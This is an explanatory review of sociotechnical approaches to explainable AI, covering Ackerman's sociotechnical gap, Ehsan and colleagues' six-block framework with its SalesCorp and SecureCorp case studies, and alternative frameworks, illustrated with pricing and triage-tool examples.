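# Sociotechnical frameworks for explainable AI: trust, actionability, values and accountability

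## Why explaining a model may not explain a system in use

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Many current models, especially neural networks, turn an input into an output through so many numerical steps that even their builders cannot tell why they produced a particular result. Staff in hospitals, lenders and sales departments still have to decide whether to act on such results. Most XAI research is algorithm-centred, meaning that it develops algorithms to describe what the model did. A smaller body of research takes what its proponents call a sociotechnical approach. They argue that staff can receive a correct description of the model and still not know what to do, because some of what they need to know is about the organisation using it, such as who has overruled the model before and who is blamed for errors.

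### What an explanation method produces

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) imagine a software seller, Aziz, who uses an AI tool to decide what to charge a client company. The tool recommends a price and lists the features (inputs to the model) that most influenced the recommendation: sales quota goals, the prices other clients paid, and costs. Such a list is called a feature-importance explanation.

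One common family of methods produces such lists by dividing the difference between the model's average output and its present output among the features. In an invented example, the tool recommends $900,000 on average and $1,000,000 for this client. The method might attribute $80,000 of the difference to what comparable clients paid and $50,000 to the quota, then subtract $30,000 for low costs. These contributions add up to the $100,000 difference.

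That explanation is local, because it covers a single recommendation. A global explanation would describe how the tool sets prices in general, for example that it charges larger companies more. The local explanation is also post hoc, because a separate procedure computes it for an existing model, which stays as opaque as before. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, if comparable clients had paid a tenth less, the tool would have recommended $920,000.

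In the story, Aziz trusts the recommendation and makes the bid, but the client finds the price too high and walks out. The model was accurate and the explanation described it, but neither covered the seller's history with this client or a budget crisis that began after the developers trained the model. Ehsan and Riedl then suppose that Aziz could have seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price, and that a director had sold the same product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. This would have given him good reason to bid lower.

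The story is an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often explanations fail in this way. A better explanation of the model would not fix this kind of failure, because the missing facts were never in the model. Collecting those facts and adding them as features will sometimes work, but the reasons for doubting that it always will are older than the current wave of XAI research.

### Ackerman's sociotechnical gap

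Sociotechnical frameworks for explainable AI come from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the field that studies software for groups. Ackerman (2000), in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, argued that the field's central problem was a divide between "what we know we must support socially and what we can support technically". He called this the social–technical gap, though later writers mostly call it the sociotechnical gap. In his summary of the field's findings, social activity is fluid and nuanced. People handle exceptions as a normal part of office work, move between roles without announcing it, and pursue goals that conflict with their colleagues'. Technical systems are more rigid because their designers must fix the categories and rules in advance.

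Ackerman's worked example was the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a proposed web standard. A website would send the browser a machine-readable statement of its privacy practices, and the browser would compare it with the user's stored preferences. To match what people do every day, the user would have to set a preference for every possible recipient and every piece of personal information. Grouping recipients only partly solves this, because a professor may want to keep a home telephone number from students in general but give it to one honours student for a consultation. The standard's designers dropped some dimensions, such as how long a site might keep the data, as nearly intractable. Eight remained, and Ackerman thought nobody knew how to build a suitable interface even for those.

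He considered several reasons why the gap might be temporary. One was that designers did not understand social life, but he answered that CSCW researchers by then understood it quite well and still could not build for it. Another was that a new technique, such as machine learning or neural networks, might close the gap. He could not rule this out, but he thought at least twenty years of failed attempts made it sensible to plan as though the gap would last. A third was that people might adapt to the software. He accepted that they would, but argued that his field should not leave that adaptation to unconscious decisions.

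Ackerman's claim is more careful than the version people usually repeat. He wrote that the gap is "unlikely to go away" and that researchers can come to understand it better and perhaps approach it. He did not prove that nobody can close it permanently, but past experience supports that as a working assumption.

The part about technique is the most dated. Language models accept requests in ordinary sentences and cope with much of the vagueness that software couldn't handle in 2000. They still have no access to what nobody has written down, and people often have reasons not to write things down. Ackerman reported that people with hidden or conflicting goals resist stating them, and that people know visible work can expose them to criticism from managers. A seller who discounted against policy to keep a client may prefer to leave no record of why. More computing power won't make people record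 such things, which is probably the best reason to expect some of the gap to remain.

Ackerman proposed two kinds of response. One is palliatives, which are ideological, political and educational measures that ease the effects of the gap without removing it. Examples are participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help design it, and the Scandinavian requirement that trade unions participate, which lets workers block changes that would harm them. As an educational measure, he wanted computer science courses to teach what software can and cannot do for social life.

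First-order approximations are partial technical solutions with known trade-offs. Email, for example, succeeds even though it meets only some of the requirements of conversation. Another example is a video link that distorts the picture so that colleagues can tell someone is in the room but not what they are doing. For web privacy, Ackerman favoured small "critics", programs that warn users about a site but leave the decision to them. The definition includes known trade-offs because a workaround whose trade-offs nobody has studied gives later designers little to build on.

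### How the idea reached explainable AI

In *Communication and Collaboration from a CSCW Perspective*, Ackerman (1997) had already extended the warning to systems "augmented through AI technology". XAI researchers took it up much later, through psychology and the study of algorithmic fairness.

The psychology came from Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Most XAI research, he argued, relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and experts in a model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He drew four findings from the literature:

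- People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which he called the foil.
- They expect a selection of one or two causes and hardly ever the complete set.
- Causes explain better than probabilities do.
- Explanation is social, in that the explainer fits it to what they believe the other person already believes.

On this account, Aziz would ask why the tool recommends $1,000,000 instead of the price this client paid last time, and a ranked list of features does not answer that question. But Miller describes an exchange between an explainer and a listener, in which Aziz's manager and colleagues have no obvious place.

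*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) considers the organisation that uses a model. The paper is about fair machine learning rather than explanation, and it criticises abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out the rest. For example, the makers of a tool that scores defendants before a bail hearing may guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage if the court uses the tool's thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But judges accept some recommendations and ignore others, so the thresholds they apply in practice differ from the ones the makers tested, and the guarantee may fail. Selbst and colleagues called this the framing trap and described four more. The right-hand column below goes beyond their argument by applying each trap to Aziz's pricing tool.

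| Trap | The failure, according to Selbst and colleagues | A counterpart in the pricing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system in which the social goal has to hold | Developers check that the explanation matches the model and never look at what sellers do with it |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a social setting for which nobody designed it | Sellers in a new market get the screen that suited head office |
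| Formalism | Reducing a social concept to a mathematical definition | The company counts a price as explained once the contributions add up |
| Ripple effect | Missing how the technology changes behaviour and values around it | Sellers begin to bargain only over the factors on the list |
| Solutionism | Overlooking that the best solution may involve no technology | Developers redesign the chart when Aziz needed to ring the client's previous account manager |

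The argument about fairness only partly applies to explanation. Selbst and colleagues regard fairness as a property of courts and employers, and think it is a mistake to attribute it to a model alone. But whether a feature list correctly describes a model is a question about the model, and researchers can test it without involving any sellers. The traps could undermine the further claim that the seller now understands enough to act.

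An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) point out that organisations depend on abstraction as much as programmers do, because each worker needs a simplified picture of what the others are doing. They consider model explanations useful abstractions because a data scientist and a caseworker can both consult one and reach a shared understanding of the model's logic. They define misabstraction as neglecting a contextual factor that turns out to be critical, and they look for it in four frames: algorithmic, operational, organisational and institutional. By that standard, the list on Aziz's screen was a reasonable summary of the algorithm but left out an organisational fact he needed.

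### Human-centred XAI and its sociotechnical turn

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, gave the approach its name. They began with a question that any claim to explainability leaves open, "explainable to whom?" An engineer and a passenger need different explanations of the same self-driving car. Their evidence came from the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They collected more than 2,000 pairs of game moves and spoken reasons from 60 players, and trained a neural network on them to produce plain-English reasons for an AI player's moves. One version of the network received only the 7-by-7 window of squares that the AI player used. The other received the whole screen, so it could cite things that had played no part in the move. Where the context allowed, viewers preferred the second version's more detailed reasons. An explanation can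 therefore satisfy viewers without being true of the model, and Ehsan and Riedl suggested that designers should sometimes aim for reasonable scepticism rather than acceptance.

Ehsan and Riedl then considered a workplace example, in which an engineer has to choose the size of the rented cloud computers that run a company's online services. The services may crash if the computers are too small, and the company wastes money if they are too large. An AI system recommends a size and supports it with past usage data, but the engineer answers to several other teams for the result. Ehsan and Riedl doubted that the usage data alone would give the engineer the confidence to accept the recommendation, and proposed an experiment to compare technical explanations with and without added signals from colleagues.

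They looked for such blind spots using critical technical practice, a method from the AI researcher Phil Agre. It involves identifying a field's core assumption, noticing what that assumption sidelines, and building technology that makes those things central. They questioned the assumption that explainability belongs to the model. They applied the method through participatory design, which Ackerman had listed among his palliatives, and value-sensitive design, a way of eliciting what different groups want from a system.

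The Frogger studies do not support the claim about organisations, since their participants watched videos of a game and were not accountable to anyone for the outcome. The 2020 paper supported that claim only with a report of ongoing work in which an organisation's culture affected people's willingness to act on recommendations. Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) provided fuller evidence in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*. They were, to their knowledge, the first to apply Ackerman's gap explicitly to XAI, and they derived a framework with a technical and a social side from two case studies, one in sales and one in mental health.

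### The model together with its users

Ehsan and Riedl argued in 2024 that when people speak of an AI system, they usually mean a "human-AI assemblage", which is the model together with the people who give it inputs, read its outputs and decide what to do next. A recommended price becomes an offer only when Aziz sends it. The list of contributions explains why the tool recommended $1,000,000, but it does not fully explain why the client was offered that amount. A full explanation would include what Aziz knew about the client and what his employer would have done if he had offered a different price. Explaining the model alone therefore cannot explain the assemblage, though an engineer looking for a fault in the model may need only algorithm-centred XAI.

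Ehsan and Riedl add that large language models make even the narrower question hard to answer. The companies behind the main chatbots do not let users inspect the models' internal values, and even with access, a student could do little with the knowledge that a certain pattern activates neuron 2142. Some developers do publish their models' weights, so access is not always an obstacle, but the student would still have little use for such information.

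The term "human-centred" covers both making explanations user-friendly and taking a sociotechnical approach, but the two are different. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey chapter, lists three roles for human-centred research: letting users' needs drive the choice of algorithm, exposing the pitfalls of existing methods, and supplying concepts for explanations that suit human thinking. All three serve to improve XAI technology, as a clearer chart for Aziz would. It would be a sociotechnical change if his company dropped a rule requiring a manager to sign off whenever a seller overrides the tool. The chart and the model would stay the same, but Aziz would find it easier to disagree with the tool and might well do so more often.

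In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, published in The Gradient, Ehsan describes a technology company that hired him because its security analysts were ignoring an AI tool for managing firewalls. The tool was accurate and gave explanations, and the team's director assumed that the explanations needed better wording. Ehsan interviewed and surveyed the analysts and found that their objection had little to do with wording. They ignored the tool because they would suffer the consequences if it was wrong and had no legitimate way to contest it. This diagnosis is plausible, and a study of how well the analysts understood the explanations would have missed the problem. However, Ehsan is reporting on his own project and gives no usage figures, so the case is weak evidence for any particular remedy.

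Two design terms from this work recur in the later cases. Social transparency means showing, beside an AI output, who did what with similar outputs, when and why. A seam is a mismatch between the conditions a system's designers assumed and those in which people use it. For example, a company might train a model on North American data and deploy it in South Asia.

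## The six-block framework and its alternatives

Ehsan and colleagues describe their 2023 framework as a way to chart Ackerman's gap. Before a team decides what to build, it finds out what the technology can do and what the people around it need. The framework splits this work into six blocks: data, model and explanation on the technical side, and trust, actionability and values on the social side. Actionability here means the degree to which an explanation lets its recipient take an informed action towards their own goal.

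### How two workshops produced the blocks

The blocks come from two workshops at a large technology company whose sellers were ignoring an AI pricing tool. Each workshop had 28 participants: six product managers, five XAI engineers, five user-experience researchers, five managers of responsible AI, four vice-presidents of technology and three data scientists. In the first, which lasted three hours, four mixed teams wrote every topic they thought relevant on sticky notes, producing 7 technical topics and 12 social ones. All four teams thought 19 topics were too many to use in practice, so they merged into two teams and then one, grouping similar notes until everyone agreed on a shorter list. That list had three technical topics and three social ones, although nobody had asked for equal numbers.

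The second workshop lasted four hours and produced questions for each block. The researchers had written a new questionnaire for each one, but the participants objected. One product manager asked who would agree to new work before finding out how far the company could get with its existing practices. The company's engineers and data scientists already filled in Datasheets for Datasets, a standard set of questions about where a dataset came from and how it was collected. So the researchers dropped their questionnaires, and the teams searched existing guidelines for questions to reuse. The teams wanted only a few, and a data scientist asked for "starter questions" to open the conversation, after which each team could pick others from the same guidelines. Six experts in XAI and human–computer interaction then refined the list.

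This is reasonable evidence that staff at such a company can use the blocks, but weaker evidence that these are the right six. The researchers had first explained the sociotechnical gap and human-centred XAI to the participants, so it isn't surprising that the participants found social topics. The list of roles also includes no sellers, whose needs the researchers learned about from separate interviews and exercises. The framework's other source, a project on a mental health tool, adds little evidence for these six, because Ehsan and colleagues described it using the blocks from the sales case.

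### What each block contains

The table below lists each block's goal and starter questions, the tools Ehsan and colleagues suggest, and the people they would involve. Model Cards are short reports on what a model is for and how it performed in tests.

| Block | Goal | Starter questions | Tools | People to involve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Learn where the data came from and what it can show | Why did someone create the dataset? How did they collect it? How did they preprocess it? | Datasheets for Datasets, AI FactSheets 360, Dataset Nutrition Label | Data scientists, data analysts, database engineers |
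| Model | Learn what the model can and cannot do | What are its intended use and scope? How did developers choose the decision thresholds, and why? How did they evaluate it? | Model Cards | Data scientists, AI operations engineers, product managers |
| Explanation | Learn what the AI-generated explanations can and cannot offer | How does the system generate them? What types are there? How does anyone evaluate them? | XAI Question Bank | Data scientists, XAI engineers, end-users |
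| Trust | Find out how far users trust the AI now and how to adjust that | Where does trust break down, and why? How might we recalibrate it, if necessary? How can we find the AI's blind spots and deal with them? | Trust surveys, interviews, value sensitive design exercises | End-users, with data scientists and developers in support |
| Actionability | Find out what users need in order to act on explanations in an informed way | What stops users from taking informed action? What would make them more confident in their decisions? How can we enable them to contest the AI with confidence? | Social transparency, interviews, value sensitive design exercises | End-users, such as security analysts or mental health specialists |
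| Values | Understand the organisation's values and how they interact with what individuals expect | Where do stakeholders' values conflict, and where do they agree? How do people and the AI share accountability for their joint tasks? What are the organisation's priorities on ethics? | Value sensitive design exercises, participatory design workshops | Leadership, human resources, developers, end-users |

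A team can use documents to answer most of the technical questions, or to find out which ones it can't answer. At the sales company, outside vendors had supplied part of the model and would not reveal how it worked. The researchers left those entries of the Model Card blank and found this useful because it recorded what nobody in the company knew. The team needs interviews and workshops to answer the social questions, and different people will give different answers.

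Ehsan and colleagues assign each social block to a level. Trust concerns the technology, actionability concerns the individual, and values concern the organisation. These boundaries are loose in practice. For example, they place the search for the AI's blind spots under trust, though the blind spots will often be found in the data.

Accountability has no block of its own and appears as one question under values. This placement is slightly odd because who suffers when the AI is wrong may depend on a contract or a disciplinary rule, and staff can agree completely about values while one group carries all the risk. When the researchers later applied the framework at a security company, the analysts there raised accountability during exercises about trust.

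The last column also omits decision subjects, the people about whom an organisation makes AI-assisted decisions, such as patients or loan applicants. Ehsan and colleagues offer the lists as examples and expect them to vary, so a team can add patients, but a team short of time may well copy the examples unchanged.

### How a team works through them

A team first identifies the problem, preferably by watching people work. It then decides whether the problem looks technical or social and starts with the block that best matches it. After that, it can visit the blocks in any order, choosing each one based on the last finding, but it should visit all six.

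The team uses three labels to keep track. A baseline understanding is what it learns on its first visit to a block, and an updated understanding is what it learns if a finding elsewhere leads it to return. A design recommendation is a proposed change to the technology or to company policy, and it can come from either kind of visit. At the security company, the researchers first understood that the dataset could be updated only every three years. Auditors they later interviewed about values told them that yearly updates were possible. This updated understanding of the data block led to a recommendation to show the date of the last update beside the AI's output.

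The team stops when further inquiry produces nothing new, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. This rule is sensible, but a team can easily satisfy it by accident if it keeps interviewing the same people. Ehsan and colleagues call the framework "generative, not normative", meaning that it helps a team find problems and possible changes but sets no standard for how much trust or contestability is enough.

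The framework also favours one remedy, social transparency, which is the display of colleagues' past decisions. Ehsan and colleagues list it as the tool for the actionability block, then recommend it as a way of addressing the gap as a whole. Ehsan and Riedl had developed the idea with other colleagues two years before. A team that follows the framework is therefore likely to consider social transparency, and should also consider cheaper options such as changing a rule. Ehsan and colleagues do allow for training and policy changes, and used both at the security company.

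At a two-day workshop on the framework with 23 participants, some staff at that company said it was unclear who was responsible for each block, and they feared that departments would pass the hard ones to each other. They suggested waiting until the problem was clear and then deciding responsibility by asking which group had the most to lose if a block went wrong. I expect this rule to work badly for actionability.

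 The end-users often have the most to lose there, and the least authority to change whatever is obstructing them.

For moving the framework to a new field, Ehsan and colleagues give three factors to consider:

- **Collaboration.** The more people work together around the AI, the more the social blocks matter. They matter less when one person uses the system alone.
- **Infrastructural complexity.** A system that combines several models may need several Model Cards, and a complicated organisation will need more return visits to each block.
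- **Stakes.** A tool that recommends music needs less care than one that recommends loan approvals or one whose errors can cost an employee their job.

These factors help a team estimate the work ahead, but they don't establish that the framework will succeed in the new field. Ehsan and colleagues note that the developers and end-users belonged to the same organisation in all three of the original cases. A hospital that buys a finished product may have nobody on site who can answer the technical questions or act on the recommendations.

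### Four alternatives and what they analyse

The six-block framework's unit of analysis is a whole deployment, including the company's rules. Other frameworks use a smaller unit, which makes them easier to apply but limits what analysts can find with them.

**User questions.** Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, start from what a user might ask about an AI system. Their XAI Question Bank, which Ehsan and colleagues use as a tool in the explanation block, has nine categories. Three of them cover the training data, the output and the system's performance. The other six are easiest to see with the pricing tool that the seller Aziz used:

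| Category | Aziz's question |
|---|---|
| How | How does the tool set prices in general? |
| Why | Why does it recommend $1,000,000 for this client? |
| Why not | Why doesn't it recommend what the client paid last time? |
| What if | What would it recommend if my sales quota were lower? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for the price to fall to $900,000? |
| How to still be this | How much could the costs change without affecting the price? |

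Liao and colleagues derived these categories largely from explanation methods that already existed, so a designer who knows the user's question can look up a method for answering it. For example, a designer can answer "why" with feature importance for a single output, and "how to be that" with a counterfactual explanation.

They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM and collected 170 questions that users of their products had asked or might ask. The nine categories covered 124 questions, or 73%. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that did not apply to AI products generally, such as requests to summarize an article, and sorted the other 24 into five new forms of question. The 73% is encouraging, but it is based on designers' accounts of what their users ask. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the question bank to study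 users' needs empirically.

Some of the designers described needs that an explanation of the model cannot meet. One worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know the reason for a delay so they could decide what to do next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. Another designer said that users were unsure what to do with an output or how to fit it into their other processes. Liao and colleagues reported such needs and argued that designers should begin with what users are trying to do. However, the original nine categories barely cover these needs, because the researchers built the question bank around what XAI algorithms could answer. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later made users' questions the basis for choosing a technique, designing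 the interface and evaluating it. They demonstrated this process on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

**Knowledge and goals.** *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes each stakeholder by what they know and want. It objects to sorting people by job because a label such as "model consumer" covers both a doctor and a patient, who need different explanations. It also objects to placing people on a scale from novice to expert, which overlooks what they learn from experience.

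They replace these labels with three types of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from prolonged study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from lived experience. A person can have each type in three contexts: machine learning, the field the data describes, and the milieu, meaning the physical and social setting. This gives nine combinations. A nurse might have little formal knowledge of machine learning, a great deal of personal knowledge about sick patients, and enough experience with other hospital devices to expect an occasional false alarm.

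Suresh and colleagues describe people's needs separately from their knowledge, and divide needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) gives trust as an example of a goal, checking compliance as an objective, and understanding how features influence an output as a task. Separating needs from knowledge lets a designer notice that an auditor may want the same detail about individual cases as a developer but lack the developer's training.

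Suresh and colleagues applied the scheme to 58 papers about interpretable systems or their users and could describe all of them consistently. This doesn't show that the scheme leads to better explanations. Its main limitation for workplace problems is that it describes people. It can include Aziz's knowledge of his client, but a rule that punishes him for acting on that knowledge can be included only as something he may know about.

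**Desiderata.** Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, ask whether an explanation gives stakeholders what they wanted from it. They call these wants desiderata, a term that covers interests, expectations and demands. They distinguish five classes of stakeholder, namely users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and place explanation in a causal chain:

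1. An explanation method provides information about the system.
2. The information changes a stakeholder's understanding.
3. The new understanding affects how far the stakeholder's desiderata are satisfied.

Context can strengthen or weaken the second and third steps. Satisfaction has a substantial facet, whether the system has the property the stakeholder wants, and an epistemic facet, whether the stakeholder can tell. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of XAI for the construction industry, gives the example of a manager using an AI tool to assess safety risks. The epistemic facet of trustworthiness is satisfied if the manager knows, or can assess, whether the output is accurate and reliable.

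Langer and colleagues searched the literature for claims about what XAI achieves and found more than 100 publications, from which they drew 29 desiderata. Most of the publications claimed a benefit without testing it. For accountability, 23 sources claimed a benefit and only two had investigated it empirically. Eleven had investigated trust empirically, of which two found evidence of a benefit, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. These counts date from 2021, but they are a good reason to treat the claim that explanations build trust as a hypothesis.

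The chain is more testable than the six-block framework because a researcher can measure each link and see which one fails. Langer and colleagues regard understanding as the route by which explanations satisfy desiderata in general, but the cases of Ehsan and colleagues suggest that staff can understand an output well enough and still be unable to act on it. Langer and colleagues could fairly reply that this is an effect of context, which their model includes. But context is a single box in their diagram, so a team that finds the fault there still has to work out what to ask.

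In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as something the practitioner designs by answering three questions: who needs it, what it should explain and how to deliver it. For a system that detects early signs of a disease, the practitioner would decide whether the explanation is for a doctor or a patient, whether to show influential features or the overall false positive rate, and whether to add a short text or a confidence score.

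"Who" has four answers: developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. For "what", Dhar and colleagues classify methods by four properties:

- **Scope:** whether the explanation is local or global.
- **Focus:** whether it relates inputs to outputs or examines the model's internal mechanisms.
- **Specificity:** how much access to the inside of the model it needs.
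- **Cost:** how expensive it is to run.

This framework recommends counterfactuals for operators, validators and decision subjects, and reserves methods that trace a network's internal circuits for developers. It is the most convenient of the four frameworks when time is short, and the only one written mainly with large language models in mind. It also explicitly includes decision subjects, offering them an explanation that should help them contest a decision.

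This convenience has drawbacks, though. Dhar and colleagues rate subjects as low in both technical knowledge and knowledge of the field, but Suresh and colleagues would object that a patient who has lived with a disease for twenty years knows a lot about it. Dhar and colleagues do ask practitioners to consider whether an explanation obscures accountability or reinforces inequality. But their process begins after someone has decided that an explanation is needed, so a practitioner could complete it without finding out that the real obstacle was a company rule.

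### What lists of principles leave out

Any framework made of categories directs attention to some things and away from others. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, looked for such omissions by comparing two traditions. The first was sociotechnical design, represented by eight heuristics that he and his colleagues had developed and checked against 306 problems in 13 cases, only one of which involved AI. The second was human-centred AI. He filtered 795 search results down to 13 papers, found five more through their reference lists, and sorted the advice in all 18 into eight groups, including transparency, fairness, autonomy and accountability.

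He found that the AI guidelines treat transparency mainly as a feature of the technology. In a sociotechnical system, people explain things too, and a user who can't make sense of an output should be able to ask a data analyst, a developer or an expert in the field. The guidelines also neglect organisational practices that could make up for an AI system's weaknesses, and how such systems keep changing as people intervene and adapt them. The sociotechnical heuristics, by contrast, concentrate on the people inside the system and give too little attention to fairness towards those outside it.

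Herrmann compared texts but did not test whether adding the missing items improves anything. He also had a stake in one side of the comparison. Still, his list is a useful check on the six-block framework, which covers organisational practices well but other items less well. The explanation block covers only AI-generated explanations, so a colleague who explains the tool has no obvious place in it. Work on the blocks ends at saturation, although the system and its users keep changing. The suggested stakeholders also leave out patients and applicants, the same fault that Herrmann found in his own tradition.

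### An example: nurses who ignore a triage score

An invented case shows where each framework would direct a team, though not how often real teams would find the answer. Suppose a hospital's emergency department introduces a tool that scores each arriving patient's risk of getting seriously worse and lists the features that most influenced the score. Triage nurses, who decide how soon a doctor should see each patient, hardly look at it. There are three problems that the hospital doesn't yet know about:

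- The tool calculates the score before the nurse has entered a blood pressure reading, and fills the blank with a normal value.
- A nurse who opens the score and then disagrees with it has to write a justification for a senior doctor. A nurse who never opens it does not.
- The model relies partly on how many symptoms the notes mention. Notes are shorter for patients who need an interpreter, so their scores are too low.

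A team using the six-block framework would probably begin with actionability by asking the nurses what stops them from acting on the score, and the nurses would mention the justification. Asked where trust breaks down, they might describe pale, sweating patients with reassuringly low scores. The team would then turn to the data block, where asking about preprocessing should reveal the invented blood pressure values. Returning to trust, the team would see that the nurses were right to ignore the score in these cases and that a campaign to make them trust it would have been dangerous. It would recommend recalculating the score once the reading is in and no longer penalising nurses for looking. Under values, the team would ask who is accountable if a nurse follows a low score and the patient collapses.

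The team could easily miss the problem with interpreters. Each nurse sees few of these patients and may not notice a pattern. The framework's suggested stakeholders also do not include patients. The question about how developers evaluated the model would expose the problem only if someone asked for separate results by language.

A team using the XAI Question Bank would collect the nurses' questions about the score. The most common would probably be why a patient who looks ill has a low one. If the explanation listed normal blood pressure as a reason, a nurse who had not yet taken the reading would see the mistake at once, so the team might find this problem faster than with the six-block framework. The team might also find the problem with interpreters, because the IBM interviews added questions about missing data, bias and the sampling of important subgroups. The bank would be less useful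 for finding the penalty, because "What happens to me if I disagree?" is a question about the hospital rather than the score. The team could miss the penalty and design an excellent explanation that nurses still had good reason not to open.

Under the model of Langer and colleagues, the team would list what each class of stakeholder wants. The model classes patients as affected parties and includes fairness among their desiderata, so the team would have to check whether scores were equally accurate for different groups. That check is the most direct way to find the problem with interpreters. For the nurses, the team could test each step in the model separately, for example by checking whether they understood the explanations and could tell when a score was likely to be wrong. If they could and still ignored the tool, the cause would have to lie in the context. The team would then know roughly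 where to look for the penalty, but would need something like the actionability questions to find it.

All three approaches might overlook how nurses see themselves. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of sensemaking, or how people interpret surprising events. Identity is one of the account's seven properties of sensemaking, and Kaur and colleagues infer from it that people will accept explanations that support a favourable view of themselves. A nurse who takes pride in spotting sick patients might keep ignoring the score even after the hospital fixed all three problems. Kaur and colleagues suggest having each member of a care team review a case separately before they discuss it, which would let the nurse's own judgement count from the start.

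The hospital can combine frameworks. Ehsan and colleagues already put the question bank inside their explanation block, and the five stakeholder classes from Langer and colleagues would fit into the values block just as easily. Adding affected parties to the triage tool's values block would take one extra line in a table and give the team a reason to compare scores for patients who need an interpreter with scores for those who don't.

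## Two company cases and what their figures show

The evidence that the six-block framework works comes mainly from two companies, which Ehsan and colleagues call SalesCorp and SecureCorp. Each had paid millions of dollars for an AI tool that was accurate on paper and came with explanations, but nearly all the intended users ignored it. After the researchers' interventions, roughly nine in ten used it. The researchers built the framework from the SalesCorp project and then applied it at SecureCorp, so only the SecureCorp project tested it. The mental health project produced no usage figures because the researchers tested only a prototype, in interviews and focus groups with clinicians.

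### Kuro, a tool for setting prices

SalesCorp spent $5 million on Kuro, which recommended prices to sellers whose deals were typically worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was 90% accurate and showed sellers the three most influential features and a confidence score beside each recommendation. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those, or 0.2% of all sellers, found it useful.

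The company recruited one of the paper's authors to find out why, and the collaboration lasted a year. Under trust, the inquiry found that sellers ignored Kuro for opposite reasons, although usage figures alone would have made them all look equally distrustful. Experienced sellers thought they knew better, while junior sellers regarded such an expensive system as "godlike" and did not feel able to disagree with it, so they did not engage with it at all.

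On actionability, sellers said they could not act on the explanations. One did not know what to do with the numbers and asked what the confidence score referred to. The designers had also assumed that one seller would consult one machine, but a team of about five sellers of different ranks typically served each client. Many sellers got around these problems by walking over to a colleague and asking.

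The values inquiry found that overriding Kuro's price set off audits and escalations, so ignoring the tool was less work than disagreeing with it. Entry-level sellers did not know how far they could acceptably depart from its price. Sellers also saw the technical staff as "invaders" who wanted to automate them out of their jobs, which made it hard for the two groups to work together.

Across all three blocks, sellers wanted to see how their colleagues had handled Kuro's recommendations. To test this idea before asking for any engineering work, the researchers had sellers pin a shared spreadsheet in their chat channel. For each borderline recommendation, sellers were to enter its number, whether they had accepted it, and a tweet-length reason. Within a week the sheet had over 400 entries, and sellers had started adding "+1" votes to useful comments. Engagement rose to 42%. The company then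 displayed the same information beside each recommendation in Kuro, and engagement reached 87%.

The paper mentions no change to the audits. If they stayed in place, sellers adopted Kuro despite the procedure that had helped drive them away. This may be because junior sellers found an override easier to defend when they could point to a senior colleague's decision, but nobody tested that explanation.

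### Atlas, a tool for managing firewalls

SecureCorp, a cybersecurity company whose clients were mainly banks, spent $10 million on Atlas, a tool that helped analysts close ports that people had opened in a firewall and forgotten about. Ports are numbered channels for network traffic, and leaving them open gives attackers a way in. Atlas was 92% accurate, but engagement was 2%. Atlas is probably the firewall tool that Ehsan described in The Gradient. If so, the two accounts are not separate evidence.

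The fieldwork lasted a year and a half. The researchers shadowed ten analysts for two weeks, concluded that the analysts were uncomfortable acting on Atlas's explanations, and therefore started with the actionability block. In interviews, they heard that the company had fired an analyst, whom they call Julie, after she followed Atlas's mistaken recommendation to close some ports. The paper gives only the analysts' version, so the company may have had other reasons for firing her, but analysts who believed the story had good reason to avoid using Atlas.

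Exercises on trust brought out the same grievance. An analyst whom the researchers call Simon said that the AI had nothing to lose, whereas "my neck is on the line" if he trusted it and it was wrong. Analysts also said that they did not know how Atlas worked, so the researchers moved to the technical blocks:

- **Data.** The company had originally collected the dataset for compliance purposes, and there was very little documentation of how anyone had preprocessed it.
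- **Model.** SecureCorp had bought the model from a vendor, and its own data scientists could not look inside.
- **Explanation.** Atlas produced local, post hoc explanations, using a method that needs no access to the model's internals.

The researchers then discussed values with leaders, human resources staff, product managers, auditors and analysts. They found that the company's arrangements made the person using the AI liable for its mistakes.

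These findings led to a second round. The auditors corrected the researchers about how often the dataset could change and pointed out that the missing preprocessing records were a compliance risk. When leaders learned that their own staff could not inspect the model, they renegotiated the vendor's liability so that less of the burden fell on analysts. The researchers told the analysts what they had learned about the data, model and explanations. According to the paper, this alone changed how much the analysts trusted Atlas, because they now knew, for example, how current its data was likely to be.

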